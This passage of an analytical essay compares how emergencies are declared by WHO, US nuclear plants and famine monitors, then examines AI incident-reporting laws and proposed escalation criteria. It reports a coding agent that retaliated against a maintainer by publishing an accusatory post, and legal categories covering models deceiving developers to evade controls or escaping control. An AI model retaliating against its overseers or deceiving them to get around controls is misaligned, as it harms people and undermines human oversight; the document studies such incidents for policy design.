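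The higher level adds almost nothing to anyone's duties under the Regulations. WHO's new tasks on vaccines and medicines, the temporary recommendations and the promises of mutual help all apply to any PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency". Declaring the higher level mainly changes the message WHO sends. Other treaties or commercial contracts could still attach consequences to the label, as some vaccine contracts reportedly did with phase 6.

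The amendments do not bind every state. The United States rejected them, so for its government the new level has no legal force.

Most of the reformers had asked for an earlier, milder alarm, but the amendments added a later, stronger one, which addresses a different failure. In March 2020, many governments that had done little since the PHEIC treated the word "pandemic" as the real alarm. Wenham and colleagues see this as a sign of how weak the PHEIC had become. The amendments define the word and set a procedure for using it, which should at least prevent another argument like the one over WHO's website in 2009.

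The new level might still help indirectly. Because a PHEIC is no longer WHO's highest alert, a Director-General may feel freer to declare one early while saying that it is not a pandemic emergency. Tedros did this over Ebola in 2026, though the milder label did not prevent the American travel ban that year. The danger is that a PHEIC will come to be seen as only an intermediate warning, and that ministers who waited for the word "pandemic" in 2020 will now have a legal reason to wait for it again.

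## How much evidence to wait for

Anyone who can declare an emergency can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a real emergency. More evidence makes both mistakes less likely, but an outbreak may grow while officials collect it. Decision theory offers a simple rule for how probable an emergency has to be before declaring one is the better choice. The International Health Regulations do not contain this rule, but it is still useful because it separates disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about how much harm each mistake would do.

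### The threshold

Let p be the probability that an event is a real emergency. C_F is the cost of a false alarm, such as lost trade and unused vaccine. C_M, the net loss from missing a real emergency, equals the harm, including deaths, that a declaration would have prevented, minus what the declaration would have cost.

A Director-General who declares is wrong only if the event is not real, so his expected loss is (1 − p) × C_F. If he does not declare, his expected loss is p × C_M. Declaring is better when

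(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M

Adding p × C_F to both sides gives C_F < p × (C_F + C_M), and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the threshold:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If they are equal, it is 50%. If a declaration would prevent almost nothing, C_M is close to zero and the threshold approaches 100%. The Ebola committee reasoned roughly this way in June 2019.

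### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A missed emergency does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, so a declaration is justified once the probability of a real emergency exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. An alert has just arrived, and 20 of every 1,000 alerts like it turn out to be real emergencies. The starting probability is therefore 2%, which is too low for a declaration.

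Then nurses begin to fall ill. This happens in half of real emergencies and in 5% of other events. Among the 1,000 alerts, it would happen in 10 of the 20 real emergencies and in 49 of the 980 others. The probability of a real emergency is now 10 out of 59, or about 17%. The Director-General should declare an emergency, because his expected loss is about 0.8 if he does and 3.4 if he does not.

Five out of six declarations on this evidence would be false alarms. Under the rule, the agency should still declare, because a false alarm is only a twentieth as harmful as a missed emergency. Most of the agency's declarations could therefore be false alarms, and a critic could not tell from their number alone whether its threshold was too low.

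Now suppose the official privately counts a missed emergency as only twice as bad as a false alarm, because a false alarm would damage his career and other people would bear most of the harm of a missed emergency. His threshold is then 1/3, so he waits when given the same evidence. Before declaring, he would need a sign about 25 times as likely in a real emergency as in a false alarm. If he weighed the two mistakes by their harm to the public, a sign about 2.5 times as likely would be enough. An honest, well-informed official who agrees with everyone else about the facts can therefore still wait too long.

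*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expect blame if nothing happens. Its ten studies had 5,342 participants, including local policymakers and AI researchers. People were more reluctant when they were the only one giving a warning and when there was little objective evidence, and both are often true for a Director-General facing a new virus. The researchers suggest letting experts warn anonymously, which could work for committee members, but the Director-General has to put his name to a declaration.

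Fear of blame can also lead an official to declare sooner. An official who feared blame for a missed emergency a hundred times more than blame for a false alarm would have a threshold of about 1%, and would declare on the first alert, before any nurse fell ill.

### What a delay costs

When cases double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2^(d/T). If cases double every six days, an eight-day delay results in 2^(8/6), or about 2.5, times as many cases.

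| Doubling time | 2-day delay | 8-day delay | 14-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.6 times | 6.3 times | 25 times |
| 6 days | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| 20 days | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

The later Chinese data on the coronavirus imply that infections doubled about every four days in January 2020. At that rate, they would have roughly quadrupled in the eight days between the committee's first meeting and the declaration. A late declaration does that much harm only if governments act on declarations, and most did not act on this one in February.

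### When waiting is still right

Waiting makes sense if better evidence will arrive soon and the delay does little harm. Suppose, in the invented example, that a laboratory can settle the question with certainty in two days. Declaring now has an expected loss of about 0.8. Waiting causes a loss only if the emergency is real, which has a probability of 17%. The Director-General should therefore wait if the loss from a two-day delay in a real emergency would be less than 4.9, about a quarter of what an immediate declaration would save. That is likely if cases double every 20 days, but much more doubtful if they double every three.

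The new evidence must also be able to change the decision. A weaker test might come back negative twice as often when there is no emergency as when there is one. A negative result would then lower the probability from 17% to about 9%, which is still above the threshold. The Director-General would declare an emergency whatever the result, so he has no reason to wait for it. The second test on the Kinshasa patient in May 2026 could not have changed the decision either, because Ebola had already reached Kampala.

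Short waits are also easy to repeat. An official who puts off a decision for two days four times has waited eight days, although each delay may have seemed reasonable. Setting the decision date in advance would help, as would using the wait to send staff and warn hospitals.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next one?

The calculation so far treats each declaration in isolation. If a false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next warning, that future harm belongs in C_F. In the invented example, suppose one real emergency will follow and a false alarm now would make the next declaration 5% less effective. This adds 1 to C_F and raises the threshold from 5% to about 9%, which is still below 17%. The decision would change only if a single false alarm made the next declaration about 15% less effective.

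Much of the field evidence comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different shares of false alarms from 1986 to 2004. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher. This is a large effect, but it reflects years of frequent false alarms, and the data cover casualties, not whether people took shelter.

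In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done in response. Residents of counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Yet 65% of respondents thought there were almost no false alarms in their area, and the actual rate did not predict their beliefs. False alarms that people had not noticed probably did not make them lose faith in warnings, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result. The researchers urge "significant caution".

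A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and did not find the effect. The actual share of false alarms in people's counties did not predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. But on average nearly nine in ten warnings in these counties were false, so the study had few places with reliable warnings for comparison.

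Beliefs about false alarms had the opposite effect in Japan. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a study of 997 residents of the Kyushu region, found that those who thought false alarms were frequent were less likely to evacuate. As in the American surveys, people's beliefs were only weakly related to the actual false alarm rate.

Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different places. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), participants received advice from a decision aid and decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, participants trusted the advice less and followed it less often when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. The effect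 was moderate. Lim and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that cutting false alarms below the usual level did not significantly improve compliance.

WHO declares emergencies rarely, so the best comparison may be an earthquake alert in Israel in October 2024. The warning system misidentified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. It was the system's first public alert. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards and found that most were still willing to follow the system's guidance. They were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. The survey measured what people said they would do, and they may act differently in the next earthquake.

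Governments, the main audience for a PHEIC, might react more like professionals than like residents, and the evidence on professionals is less reassuring. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of studies of hospital staff, links frequent alarms to mistrust, slower responses and staff turning alarms off. But PHEICs are far rarer than hospital alarms.

Frequent false alarms probably reduce compliance somewhat, but the evidence gives little reason to think that one or two would sharply reduce compliance with an alarm that is rarely raised. A document released by the New Zealand prime minister's department (DPMC, 2025) recommends that agencies assess the risk of warning fatigue before they lower a threshold. The evidence supports that recommendation, but it does not support treating every false alarm as a disaster for credibility.

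Missing a real emergency can also damage trust, which adds to C_M and lowers the threshold again. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that the failures to warn before the eruptions of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism. It contrasts them with the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière on Guadeloupe, which people later judged justified even though the feared eruption did not come.

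### A model of an agency that protects its reputation

An agency that worries about its credibility may do more than wait for evidence. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) models a public agency that receives early information about a series of threats and warns someone who cannot see that information. The agency wants this person to respond well to the current threat and to keep believing its warnings. In the model, the agency's reputation is the person's belief about how accurate its information is.

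The agency sometimes does best by misrepresenting what it knows:

- With a low reputation, it downplays threats, and it does so more as its reputation improves.
- With a moderate reputation, it reports everything it knows.
- With a high reputation, it sometimes exaggerates, and it does so more as its reputation falls.

In an interview that Medical Xpress published in March 2020, the three researchers said that credibility may be WHO's only resource, and that waiting for evidence can make an alert more convincing. They also noted that critics had accused WHO of exaggerating the threat in 2009 and playing down the one in 2014.

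We can't tell whether those two years match the model's cases of high and low reputation, because nobody measured how much governments trusted WHO's information in either year. The leaked Ebola memo also gives a different reason for caution, the fear of offending the affected countries. The model is therefore weak evidence that WHO has shaded its warnings to protect its reputation, but it does show that an agency could rationally do so. That possibility is a reason for governments to want the underlying evidence as well as the verdict.

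### Where the formula is weak

People disagree about how much harm false alarms and missed emergencies do, partly because the harm falls on different countries. Suppose travel bans add 4 to the harm from any declaration in the invented example. A false alarm then does 5 units of harm. The avoidable harm from a missed emergency falls to 16, because the bans would follow a justified declaration too. The threshold for declaring rises to 5/21, or 24%, so a probability of 17% is no longer enough. The bans hurt the reporting country most, while its neighbours gain most from an early warning, so health ministers who agree on the probability could still want opposite decisions.

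The probabilities are also uncertain. The starting figure of 2% assumes that someone can count similar alerts, which is hardly possible for a new disease. If the true figure were 0.2%, the illness among nurses would raise it to only about 2%, and the Director-General should wait. Officials can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a newspaper article about the sick nurses just repeats a doctor's report, it adds nothing, but an official who treated it as independent evidence would estimate 67% instead of 17%.

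Finally, C_F and C_M are not fixed, because the alarm changes what people do. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) shows, in a model of crises such as bank runs, that a prompt alert can prevent panic because people have reason to wait for it instead of fleeing early. A government that trusted WHO to warn it in time might likewise keep its borders open until then. The travel bans that followed the declarations of 2014 and 2020 suggest that WHO is far from having that trust. A declaration that works can also seem unnecessary afterwards, because an outbreak that stops early can look like one that was never dangerous.

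## How nuclear plants and famine monitors raise the alarm

WHO's Director-General declares emergencies under an open definition and has no deadline. US nuclear plants and the international system for classifying famine use thresholds that experts wrote in advance. A control-room crew can declare a nuclear emergency within minutes, using its own instruments. Famine analysts need weeks, and they often have to measure the condition of people in places surveyors cannot reach.

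### The four nuclear classes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, wrote new rules for emergency planning after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every plant must now sort emergencies into four classes, which the NRC's *Emergency Classification* defines by the state of the plant and the response they start. The doses in the table come from NEI (2024), which summarizes changes to guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. An emergency belongs in a class if the expected whole-body dose at or beyond a set point, normally the edge of the site, reaches the dose listed for that class, even if no other criterion is met.

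| Class | State of the plant | Dose outside | What a declaration starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of Unusual Event | Safety could decline | None set | Staff take the first steps and stand ready |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or could | 10 millirem | Emergency staff are on hand and outside authorities get current information |
| Site Area Emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | 100 millirem | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out and evacuation staff take up their posts |
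| General Emergency | The reactor core is badly damaged or soon will be | 1,000 millirem | Protective measures for the public, planned in advance |

The highest figure, 1,000 millirem, is the lowest dose at which federal guides recommend protecting the public early in a release. Security threats and attacks can also lead to a declaration in any of the four classes.

### From a reading to a declaration

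An emergency action level is a threshold that puts a plant in one of the four classes. NEI (2012), the previous edition of the guidance, defines it as a "pre-determined, site-specific, observable" threshold. It can be an instrument reading, an event such as an earthquake, or the result of a calculation.

Many of the levels depend on three barriers between the fuel and the outside world: the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling system and the containment building. If the cladding or the cooling system has failed or may fail, the plant is in an Alert. If any two of the three barriers have failed or may fail, it is in a Site Area Emergency. A General Emergency, the highest class, applies when two barriers have failed and the third has failed or may fail, so operators can declare it while the containment is still holding. This is meant to give state and local officials as much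 time as possible to protect people.

Suppose a reactor at full power loses all its alternating current at 2:00 a.m. because the outside lines have failed and the backup generators have not started. The action level for a Site Area Emergency is a loss of more than 15 minutes. NEI chose that class because long power failures account for much of the risk of core damage at many reactors. While the crew tries to restart the generators, the shift manager should be ready to declare the emergency promptly at 2:15, or sooner if it is clear that power will not be back in time. Under the rules in NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025), the plant must be able to notify state and local agencies within another 15 minutes, so officials outside the plant would know by about 2:30.

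If the same reactor had been shut down and cold, the same failure would have been only an Alert. Nobody has to argue about the classification during an emergency, because it was set in guidance years earlier.

The NRC expects a plant to declare an emergency within 15 minutes after operators have indications that an action level "has been, or may be, exceeded". The clock starts when the information is available, so a crew that overlooks an alarm can still be late. The shift manager acts as emergency director until a more senior person takes over, and can declare without permission from the company or the NRC. NEI notes that the crew may have other critical tasks and little help at the time, and it accepts a wallboard as a way to present all the thresholds.

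Plants calculate their radiation-monitor thresholds in advance from assumed weather and an assumed release. Under the scheme, staff who have a dose estimate based on the actual conditions should use it instead of the thresholds.

### How the action levels have performed

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*, US plants declared 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts in 2013, and nothing more serious that year or in the years just before it. Crews evidently use the lower two classes, but the count does not show how many declarations were mistaken or how often crews should have declared and did not. It is also little evidence of how well the upper two classes would work.

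NEI warns against underestimating a threat when a crew classifies an event, but also against overestimating it, because an evacuation can harm people. Classification is one of the four planning standards that NRC inspectors treat as most significant for risk (NRC, 2015).

Sometimes the threshold itself is the problem. The Monticello plant in Minnesota set one at a river level of 902.4 feet, so even a brief dip below that on the gauge could oblige the crew to declare an emergency. PolicyRisk's *NRC Reviews Monticello Nuke Plant Safety Updates* describes a proposal to require a declaration only if the river stays below that level for 60 minutes.

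NEI's 2024 revision removed or rewrote several other thresholds that had caused trouble. One depended on the radioactivity of a liquid sample, which staff would probably have to collect in the field and take to a laboratory. That could take hours, and crews could not have done it in 15 minutes. NEI blamed "insufficient vetting" in 2012. Another used the water level in a cooling loop, which the temporary instruments at many plants could not measure reliably. Operators now check for a loss of cooling flow, which they can see from the control room.

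The revision also dropped some minor triggers, such as a release at twice the permitted limit for an hour. NEI represents companies that would rather declare fewer emergencies, so there is reason to examine these deletions carefully. However, the NRC endorsed the new edition in September 2025.

### How the famine thresholds work

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-phase scale of hunger, and also the name of the UN-backed partnership that applies it. An area is in famine, the worst classification, when it reaches three thresholds that IPC (2025) sets out in a fact sheet:

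- **Food:** at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food.
- **Malnutrition:** at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- **Deaths:** at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease.

In an area with 500,000 people, the third threshold means 100 deaths a day. A household can be in "Catastrophe", the household version of the top phase, even if its area is not in famine.

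Analysts often lack data on one of the three. FEWS NET (2024), a guide from an American famine early-warning network, describes a weaker finding for such cases, called "Famine Likely". In 2025 the IPC used the label "famine with reasonable evidence".

Teams from several agencies do the first analysis and try to reach consensus. If they find a possible famine or cannot agree, the IPC can call in its Famine Review Committee, a small group of outside experts. This happened in South Sudan in November 2020, when analysts could not agree on how many people in six counties were in the top phase. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2020) took up the case two days after the analysts asked for help, because some indicators in Pibor county had passed the top thresholds.

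An official of the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, described the committee as an independent check on quality, according to Inter Press Service. The committee is clearly independent of governments, and most of its members work at universities. It is less independent of the IPC, whose staff co-chair it and decide when to activate it.

The IPC, which monitors hunger, says it does not formally declare famine but provides analysis so that governments and others can, Dawn reports. Its experts can therefore judge the numbers without being responsible for what follows. The public tends to miss this distinction. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors democracy, reported in the headline of *Palestine* (2025) that the IPC "declares state of famine".

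### Gaza in 2025

In May 2025 the IPC projected that nearly 500,000 people in Gaza would be in the top phase. It issued an alert on 29 July, and the review committee began work on 4 August. On 22 August the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) found famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City, and projected that it would spread to two more governorates by the end of September.

Fighting and lack of access had prevented any population survey of malnutrition, so the committee had only measurements of children's upper arms, which aid workers had taken at clinics, vaccination campaigns and feeding programmes. The IPC's threshold for this measure is 15%. The better-known 30% applies to weight for height. The committee justified the lower figure with earlier surveys in the Middle East, in which the arm measure had found about half as many malnourished children as weight for height had.

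The rules had already allowed both measures, although a critic could easily think the standard had been halved. The arm measure needs more judgement, because passing 15% does not by itself separate famine from the phase below it, so analysts also have to weigh other evidence. The samples were not random either. The committee thought they understated the problem, since many of the children were receiving extra food, but clinics may also see more sick children than a survey would, which would overstate it.

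Israel's foreign ministry rejected the finding, saying that there was no famine and that the report rested on "Hamas lies laundered through organisations with vested interests", according to L'Orient Today's *Israel rejects IPC report, says 'no famine in Gaza'* (2025). A proper survey would have been the best test of both claims, but it required access that Israel largely controlled.

Analysts estimated that 40% of households in North Gaza were in Catastrophe, compared with 30% in Gaza Governorate. The committee judged conditions in North Gaza to be similar or worse, but recommended leaving the area unclassified because there was too little evidence about the people there.

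The review was quick for such work, but child malnutrition in Gaza Governorate was doubling about every four weeks. At that rate, it would have risen by more than half in the 18 days between the start of the review and the publication of its findings.

### Missing data in 2026

In 2025, the IPC identified famine in Gaza and parts of Sudan. This was the first time in ten editions of an annual report on food crises that two separate places had been in famine in the same year, according to Zawya's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026). The number of people facing acute hunger worldwide looked roughly stable, but Down To Earth's *More than 266 million people face acute food insecurity, conflict main driver* (2026) attributes this largely to the report covering fewer countries. The total does not include hungry people in countries that were not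 assessed.

By November 2026, Houthi-held parts of Yemen had no recent assessment, and aid groups were losing access to them, according to Mediafax's *Avertisment ONU*, a Romanian report based on the Associated Press. In two camps for displaced people in Sudan's Jebel Marra region, acute malnutrition had passed the famine threshold. That is only one of the three thresholds, so it does not establish a famine by itself.

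The UN can still issue warnings without a famine classification. On 27 November its food agencies named Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen as facing the gravest threats, as Schoenthaler (2026) reported in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*. The IPC also issues notices of a "risk of Famine", as it did in *Somalia* (2026). These warnings come before the deaths that a famine classification normally requires, but carry less weight than the word "famine" alone.

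### The three systems compared

| | US nuclear plants | Famine classification | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Fixed for each plant, with a clause for judgement | Three numerical thresholds, with judgement where data are thin | Open definition without numbers |
| Who holds the data | The plant's own staff | Aid agencies, if they can get in | Mainly the affected government |
| Who decides | The shift manager | Experts make the finding; governments and others may declare | The Director-General, usually after hearing a committee |
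| How fast | Within 15 minutes of the indications | About three weeks from the start of analysis (Gaza, 2025) | No deadline; two days after laboratory confirmation (Ebola, 2026) to 20 weeks after the outbreak was announced (Ebola, 2014) |

The nuclear system is fast because engineers understand the plants and have fitted them with instruments. However, the action levels cover only events that somebody anticipated. In 2011 the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan lost power after a tsunami larger than it was designed to withstand, and three reactors were badly damaged. Afterwards the NRC ordered American plants to install reliable water-level gauges in the pools that hold used fuel, and NEI added action levels based on the readings. For events the levels don't cover, the emergency director may declare an emergency on judgement alone.

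The shift manager who declares a nuclear emergency works for the company that caused it, a conflict of interest similar to the one Guinea's government had over Ebola in 2014. But a numerical threshold leaves the manager much less room to play down a problem, and inspectors can check afterwards what the instruments showed and when. A plant also needs an adequate emergency plan to get its licence. Most of this protection disappears when the decision depends on judgement alone.

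The famine thresholds make findings comparable between countries and harder to dismiss as opinion. But when data are missing, the system can fail to classify the places that are worst off, and anyone who keeps surveyors out can prevent a finding, intentionally or not. WHO did almost the opposite in May 2026, when it treated signs of undetected Ebola cases as a reason to declare an emergency. Its open definition of an emergency allowed this, but a rule requiring a set number of confirmed cases might not have.

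WHO's Director-General has no deadline for declaring an emergency, so it is hard to show that one was declared too late. Chan waited two months after her staff first discussed declaring an Ebola emergency in 2014. By contrast, if a nuclear plant's crew waits 40 minutes after a clear reading, an inspector can show that it missed its deadline.

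## What evidence could trigger an AI emergency

AI companies in the European Union and California already have to report certain dangerous incidents to the authorities, and companies in New York will have to from January 2027. These duties resemble a country's duty to notify WHO of an outbreak, but none of the three laws specifies what evidence should lead anyone to declare an AI emergency.

### What companies have to report

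The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines a "serious incident" by its result. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

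Companies with the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with EU law by following a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Under the code, they report to the EU's AI Office within two days of a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten days of a death and 15 days of other serious harm. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

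The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission does not treat a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The International Health Regulations also encourage early reporting, by keeping most notifications confidential.

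California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers frontier models, the largest and most advanced. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

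A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The California Legislature gave companies 15 days from discovery to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. The shorter deadline is of limited help because it applies only to events that already meet the law's definition of an incident, and most of those have already hurt someone. CalMatters (2025) reports that companies must also publish their plans for such incidents and can be fined up to $1 million each time they break those plans.

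New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the state copied California's definition of catastrophic risk. Incident reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the public can file them too. According to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the law covers almost the same four kinds of incident as California's but requires reports within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent.

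It is too early to know how well these triggers work. On 1 January 2027, California's emergency office is due to give the Legislature its first report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a way to decide when an AI incident needs an international response, which they detail in a longer companion paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They considered 27 features that AI laws and other fields use to classify incidents, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor works through these in order and reaches one of three results: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer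 help, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does the applicable law exclude this field, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model? Has the developer lost the confirmed ability to stop a system? | If any answer is yes, escalate |
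| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Severity | Is the harm severe or catastrophic in any one category? | If so, escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or does stopping it require action abroad? | If so, escalate |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | If so, escalate |
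| 8. Near miss | Did people narrowly avoid severe harm from a fault that other systems may share? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

For the first criterion, the assessor also records how confident they are that AI played a part, and keeps a doubtful case open while looking for more evidence. The second criterion adds no exclusions of its own, because the team wanted to consider every severe incident, but it does follow the exclusions in existing laws.

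Criterion 3 can trigger an emergency before harm is confirmed. Gomez and colleagues think this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a company may know that someone has copied its model but never learn what the thief did with it.

The time limits for criterion 4 depend on what the incidents have in common. The assessor looks back about 30 days if they involve the same model or software, about 60 days if people were using different systems in the same way, and about 90 days if different models showed the same behaviour, such as flattering users. The assessor then rates harm on a five-level scale in each of ten categories, from physical injury to privacy, and levels 4 and 5 lead to escalation.

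The companion paper's version of criterion 6 escalates any incident with confirmed harm in two countries, even if the harm is below level 4. Almost any defect in a chatbot with users around the world could meet this criterion, so it probably needs a minimum level of harm.

Criterion 7 divides recovery into four steps: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the effects on society. For each step, the companion paper defines D as the share of the damage that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. If someone plants false information in a model's training data, engineers can block the source quickly, so D is near 0 for stopping the process. Removing the effect from the model may require costly retraining, so D is higher for restoring the system's technical state.

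Early in an incident, the assessor uses the highest value of D that the first reports cannot rule out. This follows an argument from environmental economics that if an action might do permanent damage, it is worth keeping other options open until more is known. But first reports rule out very little, so this approach would produce many early alarms. The companion paper acknowledges that unnecessary alarms could reduce trust, but it has no equivalent of C_F, the cost of a false alarm in the threshold formula.

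### The test on ten incidents

The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking at each step what evidence was available. They then changed some facts to see whether the result would change. Five incidents led to escalation, two led to alerts, and the researchers discarded three. The table gives the main reason for each result in the companion paper.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
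|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Spread to at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | A pattern of harm across borders, including deaths |
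| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | A hazard that could grow |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| A ChatGPT user carried out a school shooting in Canada after OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's chats | Discard | AI not part of the cause |
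| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made content | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm |

The test can help find faults in the criteria, but it cannot show how accurate they are, because the same team wrote and applied them and there is no independent judgement of which incidents deserved an international response. One of the last two cases is also part of the other, so the five escalations are closer to four separate findings.

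The two papers sometimes give different reasons for the same result. In the shorter paper, the Chinese espionage case triggers immediate escalation. The companion paper finds that no immediate trigger applied, because Anthropic never lost control, and escalates the case for its severity. For the Grok images, both papers attribute the result to the severity criterion in one place but say elsewhere that the harm never reached level 4. If the designers can disagree about which criterion decided a case, officials under time pressure probably would too.

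The military case scored highest for severity, but the researchers discarded it because the law excludes military systems. They suggest referring such cases to another body.

The coding agent was the test's example of loss of control. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the open-source software library matplotlib, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched the maintainer and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". Nobody identified the agent's operator or underlying model.

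This case led only to an alert because the agent had stayed within its software environment and the researchers assumed that the developer could still intervene. They found no earlier pattern, rated the harm to one man's reputation at level 2 or 3, and saw no effect on other countries. Criterion 8 then applied because an agent that retaliates against human oversight could do severe harm on a larger scale. If similar attacks had spiked, the case would have counted as part of a pattern and probably led to escalation.

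An alert seems about right for a hostile blog post. But criterion 3 is met if the developer has no *confirmed* ability to stop the system, and it is hard to see how anyone could have confirmed that ability without knowing who the developer was. Read literally, the criterion could have triggered an immediate international response to one blog post. It needs a condition about how dangerous the system is, as the trigger for stolen weights already has.

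The case would not count as loss of control under a stricter definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which applies the term only to systems that are outside anyone's control and for which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

### Why current rules may miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why existing rules may fail to detect serious incidents.

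The rules often require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, a developer must report stolen model weights only after they have led to death or injury, which the developer may never find out about. The researchers say that only California's deception clause currently applies without confirmed harm. They appear to overlook the EU code's five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights, although that code is voluntary.

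The rules also assess incidents one at a time. One Grok image might do moderate harm, while millions together do severe harm. EU financial rules, by contrast, require banks to combine computer failures that have the same root cause.

Some thresholds are also hard to apply. An engineer cannot quickly tell whether a chatbot has infringed duties that protect fundamental rights. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are clear but high. A cyberattack affecting 10,000 users could fall below both. The EU's financial rules set lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a failure lasting more than 24 hours.

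Finally, the rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end, but some harms involve no single incident to report. According to the researchers, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The researchers propose setting a tolerated level for such harm and triggering a report when the harm rises abnormally, much as banks do with losses from fraud.

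Supporters of harm-based thresholds have some good replies. A death is easier to establish than a danger, and a company that faces fines should be able to tell when it has to report. If every suspicious request for chemistry advice counted, authorities might receive more reports than they could read. Ongoing psychological harm may also be a matter for ordinary regulation, since an emergency that lasts as long as people use chatbots would mean little. The researchers themselves warn against treating such harm as a permanent trigger.

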